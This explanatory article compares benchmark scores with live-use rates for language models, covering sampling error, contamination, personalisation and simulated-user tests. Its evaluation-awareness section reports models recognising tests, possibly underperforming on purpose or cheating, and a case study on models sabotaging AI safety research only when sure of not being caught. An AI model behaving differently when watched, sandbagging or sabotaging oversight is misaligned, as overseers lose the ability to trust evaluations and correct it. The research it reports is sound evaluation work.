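# Evaluating language models in live use and on fixed benchmarks

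## What a benchmark score and a live-use rate each estimate

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for each word that could come next and picking one. It can answer questions, draft letters and write code this way. Most people use such models through chat products like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Developers, regulators and customers want to know how well the models perform and how often they misbehave. The two broad ways to find out are to score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions and to examine live use, which means people using a released product for their own purposes.

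A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators apply in the same way to every model. MMLU, a widely used example, consists of multiple-choice questions on college medicine and many other subjects. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as the default way to evaluate AI and notes that most benchmarks for text-generating models score one query and one response at a time. The result is usually a percentage. Studies of live use also tend to report percentages, such as the share of conversations in which the product stated something false or in which people got what they wanted.

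A benchmark score and a live-use rate are averages of different things, so when they disagree, often nobody has made a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and performance in the real world, and part of that gap comes from this difference in what is averaged.

### The model and the product

People use "ChatGPT" to mean both a model and the thing they type into, but the difference matters here. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and its architecture (how the calculations that use those numbers are arranged). They define an AI system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction.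 Under a recital in *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but need additions such as a user interface to count as systems themselves. A plainer word for a system that a company has released to the public is "product".

A chat product adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company sends to the model with every query. It may also add web search and filters that block or reroute certain requests. The underlying model changes too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 among the models that ChatGPT had run on by September 2025, with occasional updates to the weights and the system prompt. A figure for "ChatGPT" therefore needs a date, unlike a figure for one frozen model.

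Benchmark runs nearly always use stateless queries, meaning that the model receives each question without any memory, history or user profile. The queries often go through an API, which lets software call the model directly. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, call this offline evaluation. They use the term field evaluation when the questions go through the personalised interface that people ordinarily use. Personalisation means that stored information about the user changes the product's answers. For example, ChatGPT keeps a memory bank, and Gemini can draw on a person's search history. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) makes a related distinction between model-level evaluation, done mainly by benchmark, and product-level evaluation, which covers the model, the screen and how people work with them.

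### The average over chosen questions

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ questions, $x_1$ to $x_n$. The model $M$ answers each one, and a grader $G$ gives the answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. (A grader is a person or model, other than the user, who labels outputs by a written rule; for multiple-choice questions an answer key does the job.) The benchmark score is the mean:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x_i, M(x_i))$$

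*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets out the calculation in essentially this form. Every question has weight $1/n$, so the people who assemble the test decide how much each topic counts by choosing how many questions to write about it. For example, if they write twice as many questions about rare drugs, that topic counts twice as much in the score.

*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in the test. Its uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on different runs, so an evaluator can reduce it by running each question several times. Generalized accuracy is performance across all questions similar to those in the test. Here the evaluator must also account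 for chance in which questions were selected, so the margin of error is wider, and a lead that is clear on the test questions may not be clear across the larger set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) formalizes this second quantity by treating the questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" and the score as an estimate of that population's mean.

The super-population consists of questions similar to the ones on the test, and perhaps no member of the public has ever asked any of them. An evaluator could estimate the model's mean score on these questions perfectly and still not know how well the model does in live use.

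### The average over what people do

For live use, let $h$ stand for everything the product has to go on when it answers: the latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, whatever it remembers about the person. Let $P$ be the usage distribution, that is, how often each kind of request and situation occurs. The product $S$ answers, and a judge $J$ gives the answer a 1 or a 0. The live-use rate is the expected result:

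$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\,[\,J(h, S(h))\,]$$

Nobody can write $P$ down, so evaluators draw conversations at random and average over the sample. When the 1 marks a behaviour, such as deceiving the user, $L$ is the prevalence of that behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses a similar notation. Its unit is a "prefix", a real conversation cut off just after one of the user's messages, and it defines the prevalence to be forecast as the rate at which a behaviour will occur once the new model is in use.

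A rate also needs a denominator. Someone who sends fifty messages a day counts fifty times in a rate per message and once in a rate per person. If heavy users have learned how to get good answers, the rate per message will look better than the rate per person, even though both are correct.

$P$ is the awkward part of the formula because in live use it depends on the model. A benchmark's questions stay the same whatever the model does, but a user's second message depends on the answer to the first, and over weeks people learn what the product is good for and stop asking for the rest. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that once users adapt to a system, the model becomes part of the mechanism that generates the data. Strictly, $P$ should carry a subscript for the product, and a live-use rate belongs to one product, with the users it had, over a particular period. A company that swaps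 in a new model changes what people type as well as the answers they get.

### Inputs, system and judge

Write $V(\text{inputs}, \text{system}, \text{judge})$ for the mean result under any combination of the three, and $Q$ for the mix of questions on the test. Then the benchmark score is $V(Q, M, G)$ and the live-use rate is $V(P, S, J)$. The difference between them splits into three steps, each of which changes one thing:

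$$L - B = [V(P,M,G) - V(Q,M,G)] + [V(P,S,G) - V(P,M,G)] + [V(P,S,J) - V(P,S,G)]$$

The first bracketed term replaces test questions with real ones, the second replaces the bare model with the product, and the third replaces the grader with whoever judges in live use. A request for medication advice shows what can happen at each step.

Benchmarks and live use give a model different inputs. A test item might describe a 67-year-old man on warfarin, a blood thinner, who wants something for knee pain, and ask which of four painkillers he should avoid. The answer is ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. The item contains everything needed to answer it. A person at home who takes warfarin might type "knee is killing me, can i take ibuprofen" and not mention the warfarin, because it doesn't occur to them that it matters.

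The mix of requests also differs between the test and live use. Suppose a test has 100 questions on ordinary doses and 100 on drug interactions, and a model gets 95% of the first group and 70% of the second right. It scores 82.5%. If nine in ten real requests concern ordinary doses, and are otherwise just like the test questions, the same model is right 92.5% of the time in use. An evaluator who knows the real mix can make this correction by reweighting the two groups' scores. But if half of all real requests omit a detail the answer depends on, and the test has no such questions, reweighting can't recover the live rate, because the test results don't show how the model handles those requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states the general rule for tests that look for harmful answers. Finding none supports no conclusion about deployment without an assumption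 that links the test distribution to the real one.

The system around the model also affects the answer. In a stateless query, the model receives only the eight words of the message about the knee. In the product, memory may hold a note from last spring that this person takes warfarin, web search may turn up a page on drug interactions, or the system prompt may call for short answers and lead the model to leave out the warning. So two people can type the same eight words on the same day and get different advice. The product can also ask which other medicines the person takes, and the person can either answer or close the app and take the tablet.

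The person who asked a question is not always the best judge of the response. A response can be judged by matching its letter to an answer key, by a grader who reads the conversation, or by the user. A grader might fail any response that approves ibuprofen without mentioning blood thinners. A user who is pleased with a quick, friendly yes is the worst placed of the three to judge the danger of bleeding. On other matters, only the user can tell whether the response succeeded. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, contrast success by a fixed rule of correctness with success as the user defines it. A response with nine accurate warnings may satisfy the rule while the user still doesn't know whether to take the tablet. A grader can also lack information that the user has. If the conversation doesn't mention that the user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, a grader who must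 decide whether the advice was safe for this particular person will pass the friendly yes.

The brackets in the equation can have opposite signs, so a benchmark score may equal a live-use rate only because two large differences cancel. The size of each bracket also depends on the order of the swaps, because changing the system changes what people type. Finally, subtraction requires a common scale. To turn ratings out of five into a success rate, for example, someone has to decide whether a three counts as success.

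### Where the study designs stand

Most studies combine some features of a benchmark with others from live use, so it helps to check all three features before comparing their numbers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave people a written medical scenario, let them discuss it with a model in their own words, and scored their final decisions. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public website that collects votes. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes on them, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains.

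| Design | Inputs | System that answers | Judge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Chosen questions, the same for every model | Usually the model alone, by stateless query | Answer key or grader | MMLU |
| Fixed questions in people's own accounts | Chosen questions, which users paste in | The product, with each user's stored information | Answer key, or a measure of how much answers vary | Wang and colleagues |
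| Controlled experiment | Supplied scenarios, in participants' own words | A model behind the researchers' chat page | Doctors' agreed answers, against the participant's decision | Bean and colleagues |
| Votes between two answers | Visitors' own prompts | Two models that the website picks | The visitor | Chiang and colleagues |
| Users' ratings of their own conversations | Users' own tasks, where they choose to report them | The product | The user | Ojewale and colleagues |
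| Random sample of logs | Real conversations, minus excluded groups | The product | A model that follows a written prompt | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Replay of real conversations | Real past conversations, up to a user's message | A new model in a copy of the product's setting | A model that follows a fixed written prompt | Williams and colleagues |

Asking benchmark questions from people's own accounts leaves the questions and the scoring unchanged, so a change in the answers points to the product and what it has stored. Replay, also called deployment simulation, takes its inputs from real use, but the people who wrote them can't respond to the new answers. Unlike the other measures, which average right and wrong answers, the vote records which of two answers a visitor preferred, and both may be wrong. Judging the warfarin case properly requires both the correct answer and the relevant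 facts about the patient. A benchmark or a controlled experiment can supply both because the patient is invented. When real people bring their own problems, the judge will often lack one or the other.

Three terms from measurement theory describe what can go wrong in any row. The first, construct validity, is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark for "intelligence". If its construct validity is high, a model that does well is in some sense intelligent, but if it is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. The medication test could be a valid measure of pharmacological knowledge but a poor measure of whether people end up taking the right tablet.

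Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, if nothing relevant has changed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists human labeling errors and contamination (test questions leaking into a model's training data) among the things that reduce reliability. A measure can be very reliable but not valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high.

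Selection bias is error that arises because the cases collected differ systematically from the cases of interest. Ojewale and colleagues asked participants to submit conversations they thought worth reflecting on, so a dull exchange that went fine was less likely to be submitted. Collecting ten times as many reports in the same way would make the resulting failure rate more precise but no closer to the rate for all conversations.

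## Fixed benchmarks: what they can and cannot show

A benchmark tests for an ability or behaviour using a set of questions and a marking rule. GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test, is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. It uses word problems that need only grade-school arithmetic, and gives a mark when the model's final answer matches the key exactly. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks led from the University of Oxford, calls the ability or behaviour the phenomenon, the questions the task, and the marking rule the metric. Exact matching is the most common metric, used for at least some questions in 81.3% of the reviewed benchmarks. A model grades some of the answers in 17.1% of them, and people do in 13.0%.

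Benchmark questions come from several sources, and many benchmarks combine them. Authors wrote new questions by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, took some from older benchmarks for 42.6%, used human exams and other existing material for 38.2%, and had a language model generate some for 31.2%. Every model tested gets the same instructions, tools and limits. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduces a draft guide, says such tests are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but can't meet every aim an evaluator might have.

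### What fixed questions do well

Benchmarks are convenient mainly because whoever writes the questions can settle the answers in advance, as with the warfarin question. Other laboratories can run the same questions and check the result. Benchmarks also make comparison between models fairer, because each model faces the same questions. In live use, a new model may attract more ambitious requests than the old one did, so its success rate may fall even though it is better.

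Live sampling does worst with rare and dangerous situations. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 comes from a person who is planning to poison somebody. A random sample of 10,000 conversations then has about a 90% chance of containing no such person. A benchmark author can write 200 such conversations. If the model gives dangerous help in 5% of them, and they resemble the real ones, the behaviour should occur in about one live conversation in two million. But the one-in-100,000 figure has to come from another source, because the benchmark measures only how often the model fails once the situation has arisen.

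Some situations have hardly occurred in live use yet. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage research on AI safety. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.) Logs from live use could show such sabotage only after it had happened, and the institute wants to prevent it.

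### Sampling error

Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 questions right. If the questions are independent random draws from a larger set, the standard error, which measures how far the score would typically stray from the model's average on that larger set, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs roughly two standard errors either side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

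The difference between two models' scores has its own error. If each model scores about 80% on a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a four-point lead could easily be due to chance. If both models answer the same 500 questions, they will tend to miss the same hard ones, which reduces the chance variation in the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores on each question, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

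The simple formula suits what NIST calls generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, which covers exactly these 500 questions, its intervals are too wide. Averages can also hide differences in consistency. The models NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied less between runs of the same question on the table tasks than on the fallacy tasks, but more from one question to the next. A user therefore has more to gain from asking a fallacy question again.

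The standard error of 1.8 points reflects only the chance involved in which questions were included in the test. It does not measure how the test's inputs, system and judge differ from those in live use. If the same people wrote 50,000 questions in the same style, the standard error would shrink to 0.18 points, but the gap between the test and live use would not change.

Even the claim about similar questions rests on an assumption that authors seldom justify. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* draw any of their questions at random from a defined set, and only 16.0% include any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

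### Weak construct validity

The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They filtered these by keyword, then with a language model and finally by hand, and 29 experts coded the remaining 445. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Two careful authors could write quite different tests of "harmlessness", for example. In 61.2% of the papers, the phenomenon being measured combined several abilities, which makes a single score hard to interpret. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

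A benchmark score can reflect skills other than the one the benchmark is meant to test. GSM8K problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model may fail one because it misread the story. *Measuring what Matters* judges GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but finds it less clear that the benchmark tests "logical reasoning". Benchmarks borrowed from exams also inherit the exams' design choices. For example, a contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model copes with awkward ones.

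Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. The most relevant figure for live use is that 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. The other papers may present good tests, but readers can't tell from them how the scores relate to anything outside the benchmark. For instance, researchers have to compare benchmark scores with users' votes to find out whether the scores predict the votes.

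These percentages warrant some caution. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the coding involved a good deal of judgement. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, including some they now quote when they launch a model.

### Leaked questions and saturation

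Developers train models on text from the web, which often includes benchmark questions and sometimes their answers. A model that has seen a question in training can get it right from memory. When researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them, which *Measuring what Matters* treats as a likely sign of this contamination. Scores can also rise without any leak, because developers keep the techniques that raise their results on a popular test, and after some years those techniques fit that test particularly well. Live requests are mostly new, so either kind of inflation makes a benchmark a worse guide to how well a model will handle them.

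The obvious defence against models learning the test questions is to keep them secret. NIST launched a testing programme in 2026 that keeps models from seeing the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text. But outsiders can't check secret questions for errors or judge whether the questions resemble their own work.

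A benchmark can also become less useful as models get better at it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) responded to this problem with a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Some of that rise may come from the tools rather than from improvements in the models themselves. Even so, most of the benchmark's headroom was gone after 22 months.

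Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is 94% and that Anthropic considers the test saturated. At that level, a 500-question test would leave 30 wrong answers to study, and some of those might be mistakes in the answer key. The standard error would be about 1.1 points, too large to separate a model at 94% from one at 95%. Such a test can no longer rank the best models, but it can still be used to detect a problem if a later version of a model drops to 85%.

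A model can score almost perfectly on a fixed benchmark and still have the kinds of failure it tests for. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models released within a year of one fixed conversational test got nearly perfect scores on it. A method that adapted its questions to each model still found failures of the same kind. The test's fixed questions targeted cases where older models had failed.

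### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes in a prompt can change a language model's answers. Human exams rarely ask one question in three different phrasings, since a student who knows the answer will probably get all three right, but language models are less dependable. A model can also give the right answer and lose the mark over a formatting error such as a missing bracket. In the Oxford-led review, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data.

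Wording also affects the results of safety tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers framed requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, as hypothetical. Models switched from refusing to complying about twice as often as they switched the other way. The measured difference stayed close to zero on harmless control prompts, so noise in the set-up probably doesn't explain the result.

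A benchmark score reflects one phrasing of each question, but a product's users phrase their questions in thousands of ways. Evaluators can test several rewordings and report the spread of scores. If a model scores 80% with one wording and 74% with another, reporting only the 80% with an error of 1.8 points would overstate its precision.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested and respond differently as a result. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that the term needn't imply awareness in any philosophically loaded sense. In an early case, Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that an odd sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

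Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of conversations that look like tests and 4% of those that don't. A benchmark made of recognisable tests will measure a rate of about 1%, however many questions it has, while the rate in live use will be closer to 4%. Benchmarks can also overstate bad behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model might behave badly because it recognises that a simulation has no real consequences. On tests of ability, it might deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

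Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure systematically how well models can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues report that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked models to say which were which. Success is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best of nine models scored 0.83 overall, and the top score on transcripts in which the model worked as an agent, taking actions with tools, was 0.95.

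Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 newer transcripts and got scores between 0.76 and 0.89 from 12 models. They also found that answers depended on how the question was worded. With transcripts from two benchmarks of coding and office work, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but chose it more than 89% of the time when asked where the interaction came from. The style of the transcript also mattered, as conversations in which a Claude model had written the answers looked more like real use to every model that judged them.

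A model can identify some tests by their format alone, such as a question with four lettered options. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that when researchers controlled for format, the best open model reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and several that had looked capable of recognizing tests fell to about chance. Some of these were small models from 2024, so the result may not apply to the strongest current ones. It does suggest that a high AUROC on a mixed set of transcripts can come from fairly superficial cues.

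Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows what it can detect when prompted. To find out whether it thinks about tests unprompted, evaluators search its written reasoning for mentions of being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports an experiment on how hints about users' preferences affect reasoning, in which the rate of such mentions stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. In one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, they appeared in roughly 9% of transcripts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that these are minimum figures, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs of recognition in it, but outsiders seldom have that access to commercial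 models.

The UK institute's case study used both prompted and unprompted measures, and it distinguishes two reasons a model might recognise a test. The environment may be unconvincing, with a user who sounds scripted or tools that return obviously fake results. Or the task itself may be suspicious, because models rarely get such an opportunity for sabotage in ordinary work. To tell these apart, Souly and colleagues took real coding sessions by the institute's staff, summarised the tasks and ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. Models could barely tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests. Unprompted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus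 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They argue that if a task makes a model suspicious, the test is still representative, because the same task would also make the model suspicious in deployment. That seems right, but they also concede that a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of not being caught could pass all of their scenarios.

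Researchers still dispute whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two findings. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found little effect on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Anthropic's researchers instead altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its tendency to voice awareness of being tested, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

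These results may be compatible. Editing a sentence in a model's written reasoning may not change whether the model recognises the test, so a small effect from the edit doesn't show that recognition is harmless. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models that learned about evaluations in training may act more safely even when they never mention being tested. On present evidence, awareness distorts some results for some models, and nobody has a general correction for it. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts. Replaying real conversations avoids part of the difficulty, since the people who wrote them had no test in mind.

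### ImpactBench and simulated users

Benchmarks that score a single answer miss failures that only develop over several answers. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which the performance of 15 leading models fell by about 39% on average when they received their instructions over several messages instead of all at once. ImpactBench, which assesses whether a model's behaviour is good for the person using it, is meant to capture such effects while keeping the test the same for every model.

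The benchmark has 809 metrics, each a yes-or-no criterion such as whether the model invites people to weigh a decision for themselves. 460 test for a helpful behaviour and 349 for a harmful one. Each metric has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran them all on ten models, producing 48,540 conversations. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns. It has a character, a reason for asking, a hidden instruction to bring out a failure, and set moves for particular turns. For example, a learner who can't choose between two courses might mention at the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close. The scenario is fixed, but the user's wording varies because the simulated user responds to what the model has just written. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour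 occurred.

Helpful behaviours appeared in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for them. Models avoided harmful behaviours in 53.1%. Rates for individual models ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one transcript, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it went on to write the whole essay, which a test that ended with the first reply would not have shown.

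To check the automated judge, 19 outside experts reviewed a sample covering 18 of the 809 metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts also often disagreed with each other. On four metrics where several of them rated the same conversations, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be disputes about the criterion. The experts thought the example conversations adequately tested the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments, which is a problem with the test that a better judge wouldn't fix.

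GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models tested, and it and its sibling model Terra took the top two places both for helpful behaviours and for avoiding harmful ones. That may be a coincidence, and a rerun with a judge from another company would help to settle it. The ranking also depends on the weighting, as Luna drops from second to fourth at avoiding harm if each of the 26 source benchmarks counts equally.

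Simulated users give every model a comparable chance to fail, and they let researchers test how models treat distressed people or teenagers without putting real people at risk. Nobody has shown that simulated users behave as real ones would. Reviewers within the ImpactBench project rated 81.4% of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but a conversation can look plausible and still be unlike what most people type. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, results with simulated patients did not predict how real participants would fare. ImpactBench's users are also designed to be unusually pushy, and reviewers judged the pressure on the model significant or extreme in 70.9% of the sample. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore call the scenarios stress tests and warn against reading the failure rates as rates in ordinary use.

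The researchers couldn't rule out that some models recognised the simulation. They also couldn't test the special modes that some chat products have for learners or children, because they reached the models through APIs. A pass on a metric about independence doesn't show that anyone became more independent, since no real person took part in the conversation.

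## Fixed questions asked through the products people use

ImpactBench tested models only through APIs, but other researchers put fixed questions to the product itself. They estimate $V(Q,S,G)$ in the earlier notation. Subtracting the benchmark score, $V(Q,M,G)$, gives the product's effect on those questions. The effect may be larger or smaller on the questions people bring themselves.

### The same prompts in 800 people's accounts

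Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. Black women, Black men, White women and White men each made up a quarter of the sample. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 supplied prompts into a new chat, and copied the answers into the survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as haircuts, films and credit cards. Two were MMLU questions, one about a DNA mutation and one about blood pressure in the neck and the knee. The last two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of basic moral judgements. One asked whether it is acceptable to skip a walk with a friend because he always makes you pick up after his dog.

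For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts as stateless queries to the models that the participants were using, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also built three kinds of simulated user, each of which adds text before the question. The "history" version adds a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The "retrieval" version adds a WildChat conversation that is close in meaning to the question. The "profile" version adds an invented description that combines a one-line persona with five personal facts from a different dataset. The paper's examples are a mayor who wants better public health services in the village and a retiree with eight grandchildren, so the parts of a profile could be a poor match.

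To measure how much the recommendations varied, Wang and colleagues took 100 responses from each group, or 500 recommended items. They counted the distinct items, worked out how often the five most popular ones came up, and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is item $k$'s share of the 500. If all 100 responses list the same five films, each film's share is 1/5 and $H = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If no film appears twice, $H = \ln 500 \approx 6.21$.

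Answers from participants' accounts varied more than stateless answers on all nine questions and all three measures. When asked for companies the user might like, the stateless models named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in participants' accounts. Answers to the simulated profile users tended to vary more than those from real accounts, and answers to the other two kinds of simulated user varied less.

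Users may want recommendations to vary, since a haircut that suits one person may not suit another. But an MMLU question has one right answer, so if the answers vary, some are wrong. On one of the two MMLU questions, participants' accounts returned all four possible answers. Only the profile users showed a similar range, and they still gave the right answer more consistently than participants' accounts did.

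The researchers gave 514 MMLU questions to ten simulated users of each kind, because running the full benchmark through hundreds of accounts would have cost too much. Scores varied more among the history and profile users than among repeated stateless runs. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, where the top two were 0.6 points apart. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the simulated users' scores were also lower than those from any stateless run.

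### How much of the difference is personalisation

Wang and colleagues conclude that stateless benchmarks don't reliably predict how a model behaves in practice. The recommendation results support this fairly well, because a fall from 93% to 35% is far too large to be noise. The benchmark results are weaker evidence, because the researchers picked four questions on which the stateless models already gave varying answers, to avoid trivial cases. This is a sensible way to test whether accounts can change an answer at all, but it gives little evidence of how often they do. The user's stored information may make no difference on a question that a model gets right every time, and a benchmark may contain many such questions.

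The participants also did not write their own prompts. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a restaurant would often add a neighbourhood, a budget or a dislike of fish, and these details might affect the answer more than anything in the memory. ChatGPT users were also told to switch memory on and invited to fill in their custom instructions (standing notes on how the product should answer). The results therefore describe accounts with personalisation enabled, and people who normally leave it off would probably see a smaller effect.

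A more serious problem is that the app and the API may differ in several ways at once. The app has its own system prompt, may search the web or have access to the user's approximate location, and may run with a different amount of randomness. Any of these could make Tesla come up less often, even without stored information about the user. It would help to test a third group of new accounts with empty memories, using the same prompts in the same app during the same week. If Tesla came up 90% of the time in those accounts, the stored information would be the likely cause of the fall to 35%. If it came up 40% of the time, other differences between the app and the API would account for most of the fall. The results from simulated users can't settle this, because they show only that extra text can change answers, and the three kinds of text had quite different effects.

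The simulated scores also need careful interpretation. On 23% of the 514 questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one history user an answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. Some of these cases would occur by chance, without any personalisation. An answer that the stateless model gives 7% of the time has about a one in four chance of being absent from ten runs and then appearing in the next ten. A second batch of ten stateless runs would be a fairer baseline than zero. Gemini's lower scores are harder to attribute to chance, but they may partly reflect how well the model copes with irrelevant text, because the extra text for history users was a stranger's whole conversation, whereas ChatGPT's memory is a list of short notes.

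Wang and colleagues also say that the spread is large enough to reorder the leaderboard completely. The order would change only if personalisation hurt some models more than others, or if the models being compared had different users, since it would stay the same if every model lost two points.

Using participants' real accounts also causes practical problems. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 50.2% gave up, often because they didn't want to log in or found the chatbot slow. The researchers checked a sample of 50 links to participants' chats and could use 32. Four of those 32 contained earlier messages, even though participants had been told to start a new chat for each question. This isn't enough to explain the Tesla result, but it could matter in a study looking for a difference of two or three points.

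### Asking the same questions every two weeks

A single survey also describes the products only as they were when it ran. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same requests about every two weeks and publishes the results. It tracks refusals, cases where a model declines to produce some text.

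AI Watchman uses 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. The researchers matched these topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and froze the version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results. Each prompt consists of the words "repeat after me:" and the text of a page. A program searches the reply for phrases such as "I can't repeat" and marks any match as a refusal. The models tested are GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model, which gets the pages in both English and Chinese. AI Watchman also submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags violent, sexual and other sensitive material.

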